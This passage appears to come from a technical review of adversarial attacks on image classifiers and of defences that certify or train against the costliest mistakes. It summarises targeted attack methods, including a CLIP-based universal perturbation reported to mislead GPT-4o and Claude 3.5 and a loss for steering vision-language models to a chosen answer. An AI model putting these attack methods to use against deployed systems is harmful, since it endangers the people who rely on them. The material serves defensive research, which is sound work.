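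Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, found a similar pattern with pictures generated from written descriptions. They argue that getting a great white shark labelled "tiger shark" proves little when the attacker can invent the whole picture. In their stricter test, an attack succeeds only if the new label lies outside the broader WordNet category that contains the original label. Averaged over six networks, their method succeeded 62% to 76% of the time with ordinary ImageNet labels and 48% to 57% of the time with the broader categories. The two tests used different descriptions, so their results are only roughly comparable, and a few rival methods did slightly better on the broader categories.

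Aiming for a distant category may also help an attack transfer. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) describes an attack on text classifiers whose set of possible labels can vary. The attacker groups the labels into coarse categories and trains a substitute model on those. A text that barely crosses the border between two categories on the substitute may not fool the real classifier, because the two models' borders differ. The attacker therefore looks for the coarse label furthest in meaning from the original. To decide which words to alter first, the attacker removes each word in turn and measures how much the probability of that label rises.

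## Choosing the target label: severity against ease of attack

A label far in meaning from the true one is usually harder for an attacker to reach than a close one. The difference is large for weak attacks, but it almost disappears when a strong attack has full access to an undefended network. A test with a single target per picture can therefore make the same network look safe or vulnerable, depending on how the evaluator picks the target.

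### Random, most likely and least likely targets

Most tests of targeted attacks choose the target at random or by the network's own probabilities.

A randomly chosen target label is usually distant in meaning from the true label. On ImageNet, a picture of a Persian cat gets another feline as its target only about 1% of the time. The average success rate over random targets also does not show how much harder some targets are to reach than others.

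The most likely target is the wrong label to which the model assigns the highest probability on the unaltered picture. This target is easy to reach, but the resulting error is usually mild, so a high success rate with it is weak evidence of whether an attacker could cause a serious error.

The least likely target has the opposite problem, because a failed attack makes the network look safe even though many slightly more likely labels might be just as harmful and within reach. In *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, Filus and Cruz-Duarte add that the least likely label can depend on incidental details of the picture, such as an object in the background, so it is hard to explain why a given label came last. Two networks may also rank the labels differently, in which case the attack has a different target for each network on the same picture and the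 success rates are not comparable.

Carlini and Wagner avoided choosing a single target label by attacking many wrong labels for each picture and reporting results for the easiest, the hardest and the average. Attacking every wrong label on ImageNet would take 999 attacks per picture.

### Targets chosen by meaning

Filus and Domańska (2024), in *Similarity-driven adversarial testing of neural networks*, chose targets by their similarity to the true label, measured either in WordNet or from the network's own weights. For each true class *y*, the evaluator finds the most and the least similar of the other classes:

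$$t_{\text{near}} = \arg\max_{k\neq y}\,\mathrm{sim}(y,k), \qquad t_{\text{far}} = \arg\min_{k\neq y}\,\mathrm{sim}(y,k).$$

The evaluator does this once and stores the results in a table, so every image of a Persian cat gets the same two targets. If the similarities come from WordNet, every network gets the same targets too.

Filus and Cruz-Duarte compared WordNet with embeddings of the label names from BERT and TinyLLAMA, which learned from text alone, and from CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. They then attacked three standard ImageNet networks (EfficientNetV2B0, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2) with FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, the momentum iterative method and SPSA. The momentum iterative method resembles PGD but carries part of each step's direction into the next, while SPSA estimates the slopes by trying small random changes.

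With CLIP's targets, the attacks reached the nearest label 55% of the time on average and the farthest 39% of the time. With WordNet's, the figures were 56% and 44%. These averages combine attacks that almost always succeed with attacks that almost always fail. The next table shows the attacks separately for CLIP's targets, averaged over the three networks.

| Attack | Nearest target: label changed | Nearest target: target reached | Farthest target: label changed | Farthest target: target reached |
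|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 33% | 34% | 4% | 4% |
| FGSM | 90% | 19% | 91% | 0.3% |
| SPSA | 94% | 26% | 93% | 0.3% |
| Momentum iterative method | 99% | 98% | 99% | 92% |
| PGD | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(A target can be "reached" slightly more often than the label changes, presumably because the network already gave a few pictures the target label before the attack.)

The target's distance made a large difference to the three weakest attacks but none to PGD, whichever similarity measure was used. For example, Carlini and Wagner's attack on EfficientNet reached the nearest targets, as measured by WordNet, 30% of the time and the farthest 4%. That attack is normally strong, and in its inventors' tests on MNIST it always reached a randomly chosen target. The low rates here may therefore reflect the settings, such as too few steps, more than the method.

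Distance in meaning thus protects an undefended network only against weak attack methods, and an attacker with full access can use PGD instead. Distance may give more protection to networks with adversarial training. In tests by Jeanneret's team, attacks that pushed the label further up the tree of species failed more often.

FGSM and SPSA changed the label on more than 90% of the pictures but rarely produced the target label. FGSM takes a single step, which can overshoot the target label's region and end in a third label's region. An evaluator who counts only hits on the farthest target would conclude that the networks resist FGSM almost perfectly, even though most pictures now have a wrong label. Some of those wrong labels may be as harmful as the target, so the evaluator should also score the labels failed attempts produce.

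### The farthest label may not be the hardest or the worst

Filus and Cruz-Duarte call the nearest target the "best case" and the farthest the "worst case", meaning best and worst for the attacker. The farthest target may not be the worst even for the attacker.

The attacks were also scored with the Dissimilarity Metric, which ranks labels by how similar the network's templates for them are. A wrong label picked at random would score about 0.5 on average. When the targets were the labels CLIP rated farthest in meaning, the highest average for any combination of attack and network was 0.57. With WordNet's farthest labels, it was 0.49. PGD reached nearly all its targets, so these figures are probably close to the scores of the targets themselves. Measured by the networks' templates, the labels farthest in meaning were therefore hardly more distant than random ones, and there may be targets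 that are harder to reach.

Nor is the farthest label necessarily the most harmful. An evaluator who has a cost matrix can choose the costliest wrong label for each true class instead:

$$t_{\text{cost}} = \arg\max_{k} C_{yk}.$$

For a foraging app, the most harmful wrong label for the deadly gyromitra might be hen-of-the-woods, another fungus. Weak attacks can reach only nearby labels, so more attackers can cause harmful mistakes between similar classes than between dissimilar ones. A test that used only distant targets would miss the harmful mistakes between similar classes.

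### Attacking only some true classes

Choosing a target label means choosing a column of the cost matrix. An attacker can also choose rows, by causing errors only on pictures of certain things. For example, someone who wants a security camera to miss people may prefer that it still recognises everything else, because a camera that fails on everything would soon attract attention.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, built such an attack with a universal perturbation, a single pattern δ that the attacker adds to every picture. For a set *S* of chosen classes, the aim is

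$$f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\ \text{ for most pictures from } S, \qquad f(x+\delta)= f(x)\ \text{ for most others.}$$

Computing the pattern from pictures of the chosen classes alone does not work. When the team tried this with five CIFAR-100 classes, accuracy fell by 63 percentage points on those five but also by 54 points on the other 95. The team therefore took half of each batch from the chosen classes and half from the rest, and gave each half its own loss. For a picture from a chosen class with original label *c*, the attacker minimises

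$$\max\Big(0,\; z_c - \max_{i\neq c} z_i\Big).$$

This loss reaches zero as soon as another label scores as high as the original, so the attack stops pushing further and does less damage to other classes. For pictures outside the chosen classes, the attacker minimises the cross-entropy of the original label, which keeps that label in place. With both losses, accuracy fell by 49 points on the five chosen classes and by 17 on the rest.

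The clearest result came from three aircraft classes in ImageNet, where an attack with a budget of 15/255 cut ResNet-152's accuracy from 86% to 7% on aircraft and from 78% to 62% on all other classes. On CIFAR-100's "people" superclass, a smaller network's accuracy fell from 48% to 16%. Flowers were harder to single out, as accuracy fell by 31 points on flowers and 24 points on everything else.

These attacks are not very discreet. In the aircraft test, the network lost about a fifth of its correct labels on other classes, which a user might well notice. The method also doesn't control which wrong label the chosen classes receive, so an aircraft might be labelled as a bird or a bus. An attacker who wanted pedestrians labelled as road would have to control both which class is mislabelled and which label it receives.

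The pattern also carried over unevenly to other networks. A pattern made on ResNet-152 lowered the older VGG16's accuracy on aircraft by 55 points, but one made on VGG16 lowered ResNet-50's by only 2 points.

### Carrying a chosen label over to another network

When an attacker prepares pictures on a substitute network, a chosen wrong label is harder to transfer to the attacked network than an arbitrary error. Any altered picture that leaves the true label's region on the attacked network causes an error, but to produce the chosen label it must land in one particular region, whose borders may differ from those on the substitute.

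In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that targeted PGD with a budget of 16/255 produced the chosen label for 99.4% of pictures on the substitute network, a ResNet-50, but for none on three other undefended networks. With the same budget, OPS, the best of the seven attacks they tried, caused some error on those three networks 71.9% of the time but produced the chosen label only 11.7% of the time. With a budget of 4/255, those rates fell to 14.3% and 0.3%.

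Those figures probably understate what targeted attacks can do, because the team lists only ten steps per attack and several of the attacks seldom reached their target even on the substitute. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) allowed 300 steps for targeted attacks and ten for untargeted ones, with a ResNet-50 as the substitute and a budget of 16/255. The table gives average success on seven other undefended networks for the five input-transformation attacks that they ran both targeted and untargeted.

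| Attack | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| L2T | 85% | 78% |
| BSR | 84% | 27% |
| DeCoWA | 82% | 26% |
| OPS | 96% | 24% |
| STM | 79% | 15% |

All five attacks compute gradients on transformed versions of the picture or the network, so the result depends less on quirks of the substitute network. BSR, for instance, shuffles and rotates blocks of the picture. L2T learns during the attack which transformations to combine, and it produces a chosen label almost as often as any wrong label. Two attacks that cause errors equally often can therefore differ by a factor of three in how often they produce the label the attacker wants.

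Adversarial training made a much bigger difference. On an adversarially trained network, L2T produced the chosen label on 0.2% of pictures, and no other targeted attack except OPS exceeded 0.3%. The benchmark lists OPS at 45.2%. That figure may be an error, since it is hard to reconcile with the team's conclusion that all the targeted attacks of this kind had limited effect on defences.

Targeted attacks seem to transfer better when the added pattern contains features of the target class. In *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, Yang, Dong and colleagues trained networks that take a picture and a target label and produce the change to add. Using one substitute model, they reached the chosen label 29.1% of the time on average across six other networks. When they amplified a pattern and gave it to a classifier without the picture,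 the classifier assigned it the target label with high confidence. A pattern from the momentum iterative method behaved more like noise.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, went further and used only CLIP as the substitute, without any network trained on the victim's task. The attacker names the target class in words and computes one pattern for all pictures. Write $E_I$ for CLIP's embedding of a picture and $E_T$ for its embedding of a text. The attacker looks for a pattern δ that gives a high value to

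$$\cos\big(E_I(x+\delta)-E_I(x),\; E_T(t)-E_T(y)\big)$$

compared with the same expression for every other label in place of *t*. The first difference is the direction in which the pattern moves the picture, and the second is the direction from the true label to the target. Random changes of scale, rotation and position during the search make the pattern less dependent on CLIP.

Among the normally trained networks the team tested, the attack's highest success rates were 85.1% on ImageNet and 99.4% on CIFAR-10. An attacker therefore sometimes needs little more than the name of the label, though these rates do not show how well the attack would work on an average network.

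### Several labels at once

Many systems give a picture more than one label. A multi-label classifier scores each label separately and marks it as present or absent, so a street photograph might receive "vehicle", "car" and "person". The attacker's target is then a whole set of present and absent labels, and some sets are contradictory. If an attack removes "vehicle" but leaves "car", a program that checks the labels against the known relationships between them can detect the contradiction. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) describes such a check and attacks designed to pass it.

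Keeping the labels consistent is difficult. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attack on some labels often changes others by accident. If the attacker adds a second loss to hold the others fixed, the gradients of the two losses conflict strongly and the attack becomes weaker. The labels "car" and "vehicle", for example, probably depend on many of the same pixels.

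They add the fewest labels to the attacker's list needed to make the result consistent. To remove "vehicle" from the street photograph, for example, the attacker would also remove "car". Removing a more general label tends to require more of these extra changes, since every specific label below it must be removed too.

A severe error can require changing only a few labels. *JMA* (2024) presents another multi-label attack and compares it with Mahmood and Elhamifar's on NUS-WIDE, a dataset whose labels include both categories and subcategories. When the target was to turn every label off, Mahmood and Elhamifar's attack fully succeeded on 48% of pictures and JMA on all of them. This target required changing only 2.9 labels per picture on average, because most labels are already off. Yet for a self-driving car, failing to detect anything on the street would be about the most dangerous error possible.

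Each additional label doubles the number of possible target sets, so an attacker cannot prepare a universal pattern for every set. In *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations*, Mahmood and Elhamifar (2025) instead learn patterns for single labels and combine them.

### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models have no fixed list of labels. The user supplies the list for CLIP, and chat models that accept pictures can answer with any text.

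An attacker can still aim for a particular answer. Such models produce text in small pieces called tokens, each with a probability that depends on the picture *x*, the question *q* and the tokens before it. For a chosen answer made of tokens $a_1,\dots,a_R$, the attacker minimises

$$-\sum_{r=1}^{R}\log P(a_r \mid a_1,\dots,a_{r-1},x,q).$$

This is the cross-entropy of a targeted attack on a classifier, summed over the tokens. Wang, Zheng and colleagues define it for a model that answers questions about pictures, but they tested only untargeted attacks on that model.

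The pattern that Xu's team computed with CLIP also worked on commercial systems. It succeeded up to 84% of the time on image search engines such as Google and Baidu, and up to 80% on the chat models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Newer models have since replaced both chat models and may respond differently.

Success is harder to define when a model gives open answers. The attack by Xu and colleagues requires a list of the labels that compete with the target, and for a chat model any such list is incomplete. Requiring an exact match with the target answer is also too strict. If the attacker aims for "the road is clear" and the model answers "nothing ahead", the wording doesn't match, but a car might still drive on. The set of harmful labels therefore becomes a set of harmful meanings, and a person or another model has to judge whether each answer belongs to it. Judges may disagree, as with the mug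 labelled "cup".

The same openness can help a defender. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) compare each picture with general descriptions that are separate from the class labels. An attack that changes the label can also disturb how well the picture matches these descriptions, and a small network trained on the matches can often recognise altered pictures, including some from attacks not used in its training. The attack they describe is untargeted, so it is unclear whether pushing a picture towards a distant label would make it easier to detect.

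## Proving robustness only against the costly mistakes

A successful attack shows that a costly mistake is possible, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that it isn't, because a stronger one might have worked. To rule a mistake out, a defender needs a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no change to the input within a stated budget can cause it.

Most robustness certificates prove that an attack cannot produce any wrong label. Ruling out only the most harmful labels requires proving less, so it can be possible even when ruling out every wrong label is not. For example, if an attacker can get a pedestrian labelled "cyclist" but not "road", it is impossible to prove that the label never changes, but it may be possible to prove that it never becomes "road".

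### Games and exact proofs

The early work on costly mistakes had no certificates. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter's owner loses something for each spam message let through and for each honest message blocked. The spammer gains by getting a message through but pays for every alteration, since a heavily disguised message no longer sells the product. Write $W(x, x')$ for the cost of turning message *x* into $x'$, and $\Delta U$ for the gain from getting past the filter. The spammer finds the cheapest disguise that the filter would accept and uses it only if

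$$W(x, x') < \Delta U.$$

The owner works out this strategy in advance and adjusts the filter to it. In experiments the adjusted filter did much better than an ordinary one, but it came with no guarantee. Dalvi's team assumed that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer does not expect the filter to adapt. A spammer who behaves differently may get through.

Proofs against particular wrong labels came later. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car that reads traffic lights. Its maker may want proof that the car never confuses red and green, but may tolerate it reading green as yellow. *DeepSafe* uses an exact solver, which takes a region of inputs and one wrong label. The solver either proves that the wrong label never outscores the right one in that region or finds an input where it does.

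They tried it on a network from a collision-avoidance system for drones, which takes five numbers, such as the distance to another aircraft, and gives one of five pieces of advice. The solver had up to 12 hours for each of 40 regions. It ruled out every wrong label in 18 of them, and in another 9 it ruled out some labels but ran out of time on the rest. For the same system, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports 125 regions that are safe against every wrong label and 52 that are safe only against particular ones. A test that required safety against every wrong label would have counted those 52 as failures.

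### A bound for each costly label

A solver that needs hours for a network with five inputs is too slow for an image network with thousands. Zhang and Evans therefore used a faster method that sometimes fails to prove a true statement but never proves a false one.

For a picture *x* of class *y* and a costly label *t*, the attacker wants to make the margin $z_y - z_t$ negative. If the smallest margin within the attack budget is positive, *t* cannot become the label. The smallest margin is hard to compute because each unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, which can make the set of reachable outputs non-convex.

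Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had avoided this problem by replacing each unit with a looser one whose limits are straight lines. Suppose a unit's input can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. When the input is 0, the real unit outputs 0, but the loose one may output anything from 0 to 0.5. The loose network can produce every output the real one can, as well as others, so its smallest margin is never above the true one. A quick calculation then gives a lower bound on the true smallest margin, written here as $J_\epsilon(x, y, t)$. If *J* is at least zero, no allowed change can make *t* outscore *y*. If *J* is negative, there may be an attack, or the bound may just be too loose.

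Zhang and Evans build two scores on this bound. The cost-sensitive robust error covers only pictures whose true class has at least one costly label. It is the share of these for which *J* is negative for any costly label. The robust cost also takes account of how costly each label is. With $\Omega_y$ for the set of costly labels of class *y* and *M* for the number of pictures covered, it is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\;\sum_{t\in\Omega_{y_i}} C_{y_i t}\,\mathbf{1}\big[J_\epsilon(x_i, y_i, t) < 0\big],$$

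where the bold 1 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The robust cost can exceed any harm an attacker could really do. If the proof fails for "cyclist", "car" and "road", with costs of 1, 5 and 20, the pedestrian's picture adds 26 to the total, although it can only receive one label at a time.

To train a network, they add a penalty to the ordinary cross-entropy loss. For a picture of class *y*, the penalty is proportional to

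$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{t\in\Omega_y} C_{yt}\,e^{-J_\epsilon(x,y,t)}\Big).$$

The penalty is close to zero when every *J* is large, and it grows as any *J* falls. With a single costly label, a cost of 10 has the same effect as requiring a margin larger by log 10, or about 2.3, because $10\,e^{-J} = e^{-(J-2.3)}$.

### Results on digits and small pictures

The baseline in the table is a network that Zhang and Evans trained with Wong and Kolter's method to resist every mistake. On a scale from 0 to 1, the budget was 0.2 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the share of relevant pictures for which the proof failed.

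| Dataset | Costly mistakes | Trained against all mistakes | Trained against costly ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST | 8 read as anything else | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| MNIST | anything else read as 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| MNIST | any odd digit misread | 14.45% | 9.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | frog labelled as bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | dog labelled as anything else | 57.20% | 28.90% |
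| CIFAR-10 | animal labelled as vehicle | 16.67% | 7.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | vehicle labelled as animal | 12.07% | 8.00% |

The method helps most when few kinds of mistake are costly. It removed about 90% of the cases where the network couldn't be proven safe from reading a four as a nine, but only about 30% when misreading any odd digit counted as costly. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed on MNIST and improved on CIFAR-10, where the error rate fell from 31.8% to between 24.8% and 31.6%, depending on the task. This fits the paper's argument that making a network resist harmless mistakes wastes its capacity.

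For the cheque forger, the cost of a misreading is the square of the difference between the digits, so reading 1 as 9 costs 64 and reading 8 as 9 costs 1. The robust cost fell from 2.245 to 0.947 when only upward misreadings counted, and from 3.344 to 1.549 when only downward ones did.

Ordinary cost-sensitive learning, which weights mistakes by their cost but trains only on unaltered pictures, lowered the average cost of mistakes without an attack from 0.054 to 0.016. But the robust cost was exactly 85.197 with and without it, which is the highest possible score on this test. The cost matrix and the number of pictures of each digit in MNIST give that score if the proof fails for every costly label on every picture. Ordinary cost-sensitive learning therefore gave no provable protection, but the result doesn't show whether it made real attacks harder.

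The method's drawback is that it scales poorly. In the worst case, the time to compute the bound grows with the square of the network's size. Even with an approximation that speeds up training, the CIFAR-10 network had only six layers, and perturbations were limited to 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. Zhang and Evans say that the approach works only for toy models and simple limits on the attacker.

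### Voting over noisy copies

*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends cost-sensitive certificates to larger networks. It builds on a method from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), which treats the network as a black box. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, has the network label each copy, and outputs the most common label. A small change to the picture hardly affects the vote, because the noise is much larger than the change.

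Let $p_k$ be the probability that the network gives label *k* to a noisy copy, and let σ be the typical size of the noise in each colour value. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 0.5 becomes 0, 0.60 becomes 0.25 and 0.05 becomes −1.64. A change to the picture of length *d*, measured by L2 norm, can shift each label's position by at most $d/\sigma$. In the worst case the right label falls by that amount while a rival rises by the same amount, so they meet when *d* is σ/2 times the gap between them. For a correctly labelled picture, this gives the standard certified radius:

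$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_y) - \Phi^{-1}\big(\max_{k\neq y} p_k\big)\Big].$$

Xin's team changes only the second term. The groupwise radius compares the right label with the most likely costly label, and the pairwise radius compares it with one costly label *t*:

$$r_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_y) - \Phi^{-1}\big(\max_{k\in\Omega_y} p_k\big)\Big], \qquad r_{\text{pair}} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_y) - \Phi^{-1}(p_t)\Big].$$

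Suppose σ is 0.5 and a picture of a pedestrian gets "pedestrian" on 60% of noisy copies, "cyclist" on 30% and "road" on 5%, with the rest spread over other labels. Only "road" is costly. The standard radius is 0.25 × (0.253 + 0.524) = 0.19, and the cost-sensitive radius is 0.25 × (0.253 + 1.645) = 0.47. An attacker who makes a change of length 0.3 may be able to get "cyclist" but cannot get "road".

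Xin and colleagues prove that

$$r_{\text{pair}} \ge r_{\text{group}} \ge r$$

as long as the top label is not itself costly. The proof is short, because the most likely label in a smaller set of rivals cannot be more likely than the most likely label in a larger set that contains it. If "cyclist" were costly too, the groupwise radius would fall back to 0.19. The radius is zero by definition for any picture that the voting classifier gets wrong, even if the wrong label is harmless.

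### Estimating the radius

Computing the vote exactly would take infinitely many noisy copies, so Xin's team estimates the groupwise radius and accepts a risk α of error.

1. Label a small batch of noisy copies and pick the most common label.
2. Label a larger, fresh batch and count how often each label appears.
3. Estimate the standard radius from a cautiously low figure for the top label's probability, treating all the remaining probability as if it belonged to one rival.
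4. Estimate the cost-sensitive radius from a cautiously low figure for the top label and a cautiously high one for each costly label.
5. Report the larger of the two estimates, or abstain if neither is positive.

The third step makes the radius smaller than necessary when the votes are split. In the pedestrian example, it assigns the whole remaining 40% to "cyclist", so even a perfect count would yield a radius of only 0.13. With 10,000 copies and α set to 0.1%, a typical run would give about 0.11 for the standard estimate and 0.45 for the cost-sensitive one. The standard estimate is still sometimes larger. On CIFAR-10 pictures of cats, this happened for about 1% of pictures when one label was costly and about 20% when all nine were.

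Each estimate is wrong with probability at most α. Picking the larger one after seeing both raises that limit to 1.5α, which matters little when α is small.

The main difficulty is the amount of computation. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, note that smoothing usually takes tens of thousands of runs of the network per picture. Their method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on the network's output probabilities, which cuts the computation nearly tenfold. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitutes that need less computation, but their guarantee holds on average instead of for each picture. An average guarantee would be risky for costly mistakes, because the failures could be concentrated in one rare class, such as malignant tumours.

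### Training for a larger radius

The certificate works with any network, but it is stronger if the network is trained for it. The radius depends on counting votes, so it has no useful gradient. Xin's team replaces the counts with the network's average softmax probabilities over noisy copies, and adds a penalty to the usual loss on noisy pictures. The penalty is $\gamma - r$ for a picture whose approximate radius *r* lies between 0 and a cut-off γ, and zero for other pictures. For costly classes, the training sums this penalty over the costly labels, weighted by cost, and uses a higher cut-off (16 instead of 4).

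The next table shows the share of relevant CIFAR-10 pictures that the certificate protects against every costly label, for changes of L2 length 0.5 and with σ = 0.5. The first results column shows the best of four ordinary training methods for smoothing. The second shows the best of three of these methods after the team gave extra weight to pictures from the costly classes.

| Costly mistakes | Ordinary training | Extra weight | Xin's method |
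|---|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled as anything else | 27.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| Bird or deer labelled as anything else | 30.2% | 43.3% | 46.8% |
| Cat labelled as dog | 58.0% | 80.4% | 92.4% |
| Cat labelled as bird, deer or dog | 45.2% | 75.3% | 80.4% |

Much of the gain comes from the extra weight alone. When the mistake to prevent is labelling a cat as anything else, the new penalty adds little more than a percentage point. It helps more when only one mistake matters, and it keeps overall accuracy at about 67%, slightly above the other methods.

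That accuracy is low for CIFAR-10 because noise of this size hides much of the image. With σ at 0.25, accuracy rises to about 80%, but the certificates cover shorter distances. Doubling the weight on the penalties from the team's chosen setting raised the share of protected cats from 51% to 81% but lowered overall accuracy from 67% to 58%.

Xin and colleagues also compared their method with Zhang and Evans's, for changes of length 0.25. When the mistake to prevent was labelling a cat as a dog, the two methods protected almost the same share of pictures (93.5% and 92.4%), but the newer method labelled 80.9% of all untouched pictures correctly, compared with 61.2% for the older one. When labelling a cat as a dog was given a cost of 10 and labelling it as a bird or a deer a cost of 1, the robust cost was 2.39 with the newer method and 2.78 with the older.

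The newer method also runs on full ImageNet, which the older one cannot handle. It protected 84% of street signs, compared with 70% for the best ordinary training, and 76% of traffic lights, compared with 67%. Its overall accuracy was about five percentage points lower than the best ordinary method's. One of the simpler reweighted methods protected 78% of traffic lights, but with 50 validation pictures per class, that is a difference of one picture.

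### Skin lesions

The most realistic test used HAM10k, a set of 10,015 photographs of skin lesions. The classifier had to decide whether each lesion was malignant or benign, and missing a malignant one counted ten times as much as a false alarm.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Malignant lesions detected | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary method | 82.7% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| Best reweighted method | 81.8% | 23.5% | 21.7% |
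| Xin's method | 83.2% | 41.3% | 34.4% |

The certified share presumably refers to malignant lesions, since it never exceeds the share detected. The improvement is large, but the best classifier still misses 59% of malignant lesions even without an attack. Most lesions in the set are benign, so a classifier can be fairly accurate while rarely labeling a lesion malignant. For this task, ordinary errors are a bigger problem than attacks, and certifying robustness cannot correct them.

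### Mistakes with a cost of zero

If the evaluator was wrong to treat "cyclist" as harmless in the pedestrian example, the radius of 0.47 is misleading, because a change only slightly larger than 0.19 may produce that label.

Training can also shift errors towards mistakes that the cost matrix counts as zero. When only mistakes on cats were costly, a classifier trained with Xin's method mislabelled 11.1% of untouched cat pictures, compared with 40.1% for one of the ordinary methods. It did this partly by answering "cat" more often, and the share of dogs labelled as cats rose from 13.6% to 44.3%. Other errors on dogs became rarer, but the total error rate on dogs rose from 31% to more than 50%.

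In the extreme case, a classifier that labels everything "cat" would have a perfect score for cats. More generally, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a classifier that always gives the same answer can be certified everywhere and still be useless. An evaluator should therefore report accuracy for each class next to the certified share, and give even minor mistakes a small penalty.

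### Changes outside the budget

The proof covers only changes shorter than the radius, and the usual radii are small. A change of L2 length 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, moves each colour value by only about 2.3 of its 255 steps. Spread over an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it moves each value by about a third of a step. The usual limit of 8/255 per value allows a change of length 1.74 on CIFAR-10, and Xin's team found little benefit from cost-sensitive training beyond about 1.5.

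Rotating or shifting a picture slightly can produce a far larger L2 distance than the certificate covers, so the certificate doesn't protect against these changes. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search. They also point out that an altered picture can have its own certificate. If an attacker has already changed the label from "pedestrian" to "road", that certificate may prove that "road" is very stable.

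### When the true label is unknown

Both cost-sensitive methods use the true label to look up which mistakes are costly. That label is available in a test set, but a car in use has only its classifier's guess. The true label isn't needed if the same wrong labels are costly whatever the picture shows. A carmaker worried about obstacles being labelled "road" can check, for each picture the classifier doesn't label "road", how large a change would make it do so.

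*Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) offers a more general solution, although Xin's team describes Zhang and Evans's method as the only earlier one for a similar problem. The user lists groups of labels that may acceptably be confused with one another. The network then looks for a set of top-scoring labels that falls within one group and that no allowed change to the picture can alter. If there is no such set, it rejects the picture. The proof uses a limit on how fast the gap between two logits can change, so it needs little more computation than one run of the network and no sampling.

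On CIFAR-100, with the superclasses as groups and an L2 budget of 0.141, 32.3% of pictures had their true label in a certified set, compared with 28.1% for a standard certificate. The gain may be modest because the condition is stricter than necessary. If the top label is always "Persian cat" or "Siamese cat" but "sedan" sometimes comes second, the prediction is always a cat, yet this certificate can fail because the top two labels can change.

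A system can also certify a broader label instead of giving no answer. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) does this for systems that label every part of a street scene. When the predictions on noisy copies of the image are split between "rider" and "person", the system certifies "human", which may be all the information a car needs to brake.

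## Training a model to make milder mistakes under attack

Certificates cover only small changes to a picture, so most defenders rely on adversarial training and test the result with attacks. Several teams have adapted the training to make the remaining mistakes milder. Their gains are mostly small compared with those from ordinary adversarial training, and two of the methods made it easier for attacks to push a network's prediction out of the right superclass.

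### What ordinary adversarial training achieves

Ordinary adversarial training ignores superclasses, but it still improves superclass accuracy under attack, because a model that labels a picture correctly also gets its superclass right. Under the strongest superclass attack that Ma and colleagues ran on CIFAR-100, adversarial training raised superclass accuracy from 0% to 24.0%, and TRADES raised it to 28.8%. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised it from 0% to 72.0%, and TRADES to 79.8%.

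Adversarial training also seems to make networks represent related classes more similarly. In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) removed the non-linear steps from networks, leaving one list of weights per class, and measured the cosine similarity between the lists. In adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, it was close to 1 for two animals or two vehicles and close to −1 for an animal and a vehicle. Networks without adversarial training did not show this clear split. Bai's team then added a loss term that pulls the outputs for classes in the same group towards their average, and reported that this improved robustness.

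But the typical mistake does not become milder. Abreu and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network's mistakes were considerably more severe than an ordinary network's, even on heavily altered pictures. They suggest that ordinary networks use faint patterns, invisible to people, that help keep mistakes among related classes. Adversarial training discourages a network from using these patterns. The training therefore prevents many severe mistakes under attack by preventing mistakes in general.

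### A separate network for each superclass

Ma's team designed the hierarchically adversarially robust (HAR) network to protect superclasses directly. One network, the coarse network, estimates the probability of each superclass *z*. Each superclass also has its own fine network, which divides the probability among the classes inside it. The final probability of a label *y* in superclass *z* is the product

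$$P(y \mid x) = P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z).$$

The team trains each network separately on attacked pictures. CIFAR-100 requires 21 networks with about 103 million adjustable weights in total, while the single network used for comparison has 25.6 million.

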